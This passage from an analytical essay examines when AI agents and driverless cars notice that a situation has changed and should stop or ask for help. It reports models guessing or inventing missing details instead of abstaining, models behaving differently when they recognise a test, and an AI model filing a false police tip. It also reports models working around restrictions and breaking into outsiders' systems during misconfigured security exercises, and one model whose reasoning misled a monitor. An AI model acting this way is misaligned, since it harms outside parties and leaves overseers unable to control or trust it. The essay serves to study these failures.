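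Fixes can also fail when the surrounding text changes. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given a set of reasoning steps to follow. When the same steps were part of a longer prompt from a commercial product, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and in six of 20 with another.

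### Thin training or endless patching

One explanation of these failures is that training data covers some facts sparsely. For example, people seldom write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. On this view, larger models and longer reasoning will fill the gaps. A less hopeful explanation is that each fix covers only the alterations developers know about, so models can still fail on the next one.

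The rise in SimpleBench scores favours the thin-training explanation. So does the improvement between neighbouring versions on Wu and colleagues' requests, from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 54.8% for 4.7, and from 41.2% for GPT-5.4 to 45.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, which is hard to explain by patches for known cases. But a player who misjudges what matters in a game soon stops making progress and can take this as a sign to think again, whereas a model that recommends walking to the car wash gets no comparable sign.

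Other results suggest that progress is uneven. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective of the ten models on Li and colleagues' pairs, but it came tenth of 12 on Wu and colleagues' requests, avoiding the trap in only 14.4% of them. The tests differ in form. A choice between walking and driving directs attention to how to travel, while a request for a plan prompts the model to start planning. Even so, a general ability to find what matters should carry over better than this. Newer models are not always better either. DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) was more selective than GPT-5.4 (March 2026), and telling GPT-5.4 to think step by step made almost no difference.

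More capable models clearly do better, and models now handle most written problems of the kinds researchers have published. It is less clear how much of this ability carries over to unpublished kinds. Researchers could test this by inventing new families of altered problems for each generation of models and keeping them secret until that generation is finished. Every problem would need a version with the hidden condition and a version without it, and people would have to find the new families about as easy as the old ones. If the models' training merely covers some kinds of problem thinly, selectivity on a family's first use should rise with each generation and approach the level on published families. If developers are patching known cases, scores on published families will rise while each new family starts about as low as the last.

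The researchers would have to choose the problems without looking at how models answer them, because anyone who searches for failures will find some in any imperfect reasoner. Psychologists, for example, adjusted the image of a gorilla in a fingerprint until half of their volunteers missed it. Li and colleagues have already done much of what this test requires. They fixed their pairs before querying any model and used human ratings to decide which to keep. They have also released the pairs, which could serve as the published family.

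## Whether deployed agents stop or ask for help

An agent that detects a problem may still carry on, as GLM-5.1 often did with requests it had recognised as impossible. Whether it stops or asks for help depends partly on what its training rewarded and partly on circumstances such as whether anyone is available to answer.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" is never the best reply under this kind of marking. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance $p > 0$ of being right, so giving it earns $p$ points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

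Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model can answer 800 correctly without guessing. It scores 80% if it answers "I don't know" to the rest and about 85% if it guesses, so a developer who compares the two scores will prefer the version that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a guess earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when

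$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. But of the influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that WildBench's marking guide still seems to score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with a few minor fabrications.

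This argument about incentives doesn't prove that they cause models to guess. For that, we need to look at how training affects a model's willingness to abstain.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

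Models almost always abstained on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never did on one set of medical questions that called for it. Model size made hardly any difference. A Llama model with 405 billion weights was about as good at abstaining as one with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, or declining to answer when they should. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. This happened even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most, and the models often made up missing details so they could solve a problem. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

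The best evidence about the cause comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, then fell after the stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to give definite ones. The result fits the argument about marking, and it is more persuasive than a comparison of unrelated models because the copies differ only in how far their training had gone.

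The reasoning models often wrote down doubts while working on a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Both results suggest that the models recognise the problem but fail to act on it. However, the written doubts are weaker evidence than they look, because some of them were habitual. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted a doubt in the reasoning as abstention, models also "abstained" on more questions that they should have answered, especially the model whose training had encouraged it to keep criticising itself.

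A few of the questions come close to testing whether a model notices change, because their answers had changed since the model was trained. On these questions, models that were more accurate in general tended to be worse at abstaining. A model with more knowledge may attempt more answers without being any better at recognising which parts of its knowledge are out of date.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025. *AgentAbstain* found a similar weakness in most of the 2026 agents it tested, but not in Claude Opus 4.7, so an agent can be good at tasks and still hold back when it should. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a description of the situations in which they should abstain, the models abstained more often, with little increase in abstaining at the wrong time. But a person had to write that description, and it covered the situations in the test.

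### Predicting one's own success

An agent could decide when to ask by estimating its own chance of success. Such an estimate is calibrated if

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{estimate} = q) = q,$$

so that the agent succeeds in about 70% of the tasks on which it gives itself a 70% chance. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a 2022 result by Kadavath and colleagues that, with the right prompt, language models can estimate whether their answers are correct, and that larger models are better calibrated. They also mention several studies in which the confidence that models expressed in words was a poor guide and didn't carry over well to new kinds of question.

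Good calibration also doesn't ensure that an agent asks for help when it needs to. Suppose the hospital delivery robot mishandles one doorway in 1,000, always because of a fire drill, and gives itself a 99.9% chance of success at every doorway. It is perfectly calibrated, but it will never ask for help during a drill. To do so, it would have to treat the flashing beacons as relevant and lower its estimate at doorways that have them. If the hospital started holding drills every week, the robot would no longer be calibrated, even though nothing in the robot had changed.

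### Knowing what kind of situation it is

Language models can often tell a test from real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, October 2025). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from late 2026, Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice.

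*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a study at OpenAI of how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six gave good responses less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was about improved its behaviour substantially if the description was right and worsened it if the description was wrong.

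So an agent can recognise what kind of situation it is in and still misjudge what matters there. The result also means that tests such as *AgentAbstain* may understate how often agents stop in real use, though Hsu and Arnesen measured different tasks. Recognising a new context does not lead an agent to doubt its aim, either. A model may conclude that it is in a test, or on the real internet, and pursue the same task with that in mind.

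### Actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that its models took on real websites, against its intentions, during tests and internal use. The report groups them into four categories. In one, a model submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. The others mostly involved getting past a restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

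The best-known case is a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about the case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator.

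Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic said the model was apparently only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

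If Anthropic is right, the model handled the page as it would have handled any other page with a form. A made-up enquiry wastes a little of somebody's time on many websites, but here it mattered whether the message was true and who would read it. The model's message was about the case, so it had registered the subject of the page but probably failed to give it enough weight. The instructions didn't help because nobody had thought of murder inquiries when writing them. A temporary worker with the same instructions would very likely have stopped to ask, even without a rule about murder inquiries.

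Anthropic calls most of the other behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The October account covers only cases in which models went too far, so it doesn't show how often models in the same position stop.

An earlier investigation, which Anthropic carried out in September 2026, comes closer to answering that question. It covered four incidents that Anthropic regards as considerably more serious. In each, a model was working on a security exercise, and its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet, and it gained access to systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth.

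| Model | What its written reasoning took the situation to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary | Carried on |
| An internal research model | At first a complete copy of the internet, later the real one | Stopped as soon as it realised |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Carried on |

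Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of an agent that noticed the change but did not question its task. It recognised that its target was real but almost never checked whether it had permission. To find out what would have stopped it, Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the record and altered what it saw. The model went ahead much less often when there were added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

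Clues had less effect on Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single pieces of the evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model therefore had the information, but the task seems to have distorted its interpretation. Bilalić's chess players had a similar problem, as their eyes kept returning to whatever suited their first idea.

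The research model decided to stop in the original run but continued in most of the reruns. Agents also need to be given a way to stop. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has examined only briefly, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after concluding, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. The incidents also seem to be rare, as Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught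 the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

### Limits in writing

For driverless cars, engineers write part of the boundary down. The industry's standard vocabulary, SAE International's J3016 (2021), defines two terms that matter here:

- The **operational design domain**, the conditions for which engineers designed a driving system, can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and can require certain features of the road or traffic to be present or absent.
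- A **minimal risk condition** is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Depending on the circumstances, the car might stop in its lane, pull off the road or return to a depot.

Together they set out in writing how the car recognises a situation outside its competence. The car checks whether it is still inside its domain, and if not, it brings itself to a safe stop. An engineer can read the list and a regulator can change it without having to work out what a neural network has learned.

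Listing the conditions under which a self-driving car may operate runs into the qualification problem, since nobody can write down everything that must hold for driving to go well. Suppose the car is limited to "mapped city streets, no heavy snow, no flooding". If a power cut puts out the traffic lights, all of these conditions still hold. The engineers could add "working traffic lights", but they would still need to think of marathons, gas leaks and film crews.

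Listing the conditions in which the car may drive, instead of those in which it may not, does not exclude every unforeseen situation. An approved description such as "a dry street in daylight" also fits a dry street in daylight with a gas leak. Any description short enough to write leaves things out, and what it leaves out may matter.

The car also has to detect each condition on the list. It can check its position against a map, and a weather service can report snow. "No active roadworks" is harder to check because the car relies on its trained networks to recognise roadworks when it meets them, so a limit of this kind is only as reliable as that recognition.

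### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers. It put out the traffic lights across a third of the city, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

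A traffic light that is out is a good example of a relevance shift. Normally the light's colour determines whether a car should go. When the light is out, the decision depends on who arrived first and whether the other drivers are giving way, or on the signals of a police officer in the junction.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

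Smart Cities Dive reports that the requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond. The company told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

A car that asked for help had detected that the traffic light was out and treated this as important, which is what a cautious designer would want from a single car. But the process relied on somebody being free to answer. That had always been true before, and no single car could detect when it wasn't. According to a Reuters story on LexisNexis (2025), Waymo had set up its confirmation process in the early days of the service, and by December 2025 the company had more than 2,500 cars. Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* notes that the checks had worked well in smaller incidents.

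The power cut also shows a weakness in the idea of a minimal risk condition. A car stopped in the middle of a junction is stable and unlikely to hit anything, but it blocks other traffic. The definition concerns the risk of a crash, so engineers have to consider separately how a stopped car might delay an ambulance behind it.

### The construction closure

In November 2026 Waymo had the opposite problem, with cars that kept going. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones on freeways near San Francisco, and that one had tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways and called the cars "an imminent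 hazard to public safety". The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo then paused all its driverless freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such pause that year. Its cars kept driving on city streets.

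A closed lane has the same surface and markings as an open one, but cones or a sign show that it is closed. A car that drives in may have failed to detect the cones, or it may have detected them and found a gap wide enough to drive through. These failures look the same from outside, as they did with the hospital robot and its beacon. A car trying to get round police vehicles in the traffic break had presumably detected them, but it may have treated them as slow traffic.

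It also matters that this happened repeatedly, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake. A single gap in what they have learned can cause trouble at one closure after another, whereas if one human driver misreads a closure, the next may read it correctly.

Waymo also publishes comparisons with human drivers, in which its cars have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile. The company makes the comparisons itself, but the difference is large. An agent can evidently be much safer than people overall and still sometimes fail to recognise a situation in which it should stop.

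A crash rate averages over mostly ordinary driving, so rare conditions have little effect on it. It also excludes incidents without a crash, such as a car blocking a junction or driving through a construction site without causing harm.

### Learned and written boundaries

The new written limit in the department's order applied to freeways, although the cars had trouble with closures and traffic breaks, not with freeways in general. A freeway limit is easier to check, because both a car and an inspector can reliably tell from a map whether the car is on a freeway. A limit of "no active construction zones" would have been more accurate but nearly useless, because the problem may have been that the cars failed to recognise those zones.

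Written boundaries therefore tend to be cruder than the boundary of competence. They rule out many trips that would have gone well, but people can check them. They can also change quickly, since Waymo could obey the DMV's freeway order without retraining anything. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered both Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing.

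A learned boundary can be finer than one written by hand and can cover situations that nobody listed. A network trained on many kinds of disruption might slow down for a new kind. But nobody can identify such a boundary by inspecting the network's weights, and it may be missing where nothing in training led the network to learn one.

The boundaries of language-model agents are mostly learned, with a few written into their instructions. The list given to Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small operational design domain, and it failed as such lists usually do. Its designers could have used a crude limit here too, such as a ban on submitting any form. After the October investigation, Anthropic chose an even cruder limit, cutting off live internet access for all its internal tests until it had confirmed that its monitoring worked.

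It seems sensible to use both written limits and a learned sense of when to ask. Written limits suit conditions that something outside the agent can check, such as its location, the weather or the number of staff on duty. Inside those limits, the agent needs the learned sense, but it is hard to plan for how often it will ask. Goel and colleagues proved guarantees for agents that may stop, but these limit how often an agent stops in its training environment, not in a new one. A company therefore can't predict how many requests its agents will make on a bad day from the number they make on ordinary days.

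### When many agents ask at once

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each asks for help once every two hours on average, so about 500 requests arrive each hour. If an answer takes one minute, 12 staff can handle 720 requests an hour. As long as the cars ask independently of one another, the standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$, so the hourly number will usually stay within about 45 of the average, well below what 12 staff can handle.

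Then the power fails, and 600 of the cars ask for help within five minutes. The staff answer 60 requests in that time, which leaves 540. The last car waits another 45 minutes. To answer all 600 in five minutes, the company would need 120 people, and most of them would have nothing to do on other days.

The cost of asking should affect whether an agent asks. If going ahead has a probability $p$ of a mistake that costs $C$, and asking costs $k$ in delay and obstruction, the agent should ask when

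$$pC > k.$$

Suppose the mistake is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay and has a probability of 1%. Asking is worthwhile if the answer takes a minute, but not if it takes 45. But the power cut may also make a mistake more likely, and if $p$ rises to 5%, asking is worthwhile even with a 45-minute wait. The car should therefore weigh the risk of a mistake against the wait, rather than ask whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold or give up whenever the queue is long.

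Experiments on asking for help have mostly left out the possibility that the helper is busy. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues and by Danesh and colleagues, the expert was always available. Software agents could have the same difficulty as the cars. One person may comfortably supervise 40 agents that run into unrelated problems, but if a service they all use stops working, they may all ask for help at once. A busy supervisor might then approve requests without reading them, and asking would no longer be a safeguard.

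When the requests have a common cause, though, one answer may serve them all, so nobody has to tell 600 cars separately that the power is out. Waymo responded with an update that gives its whole fleet information about power cuts, so that the cars can cross junctions more decisively, and with fewer requests for help, when the traffic lights are out.

This should work well in the next power cut, but a shared answer can also be wrong everywhere at once. After an earthquake the lights would be dark too, and a car that has learned to be decisive at dark signals would need to notice that the road ahead might be damaged. In the Reuters story, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, made a similar point about the requests for help. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," he said. He and another researcher, Missy Cummings, want operators to meet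 extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, to ensure they can handle large-scale failures.
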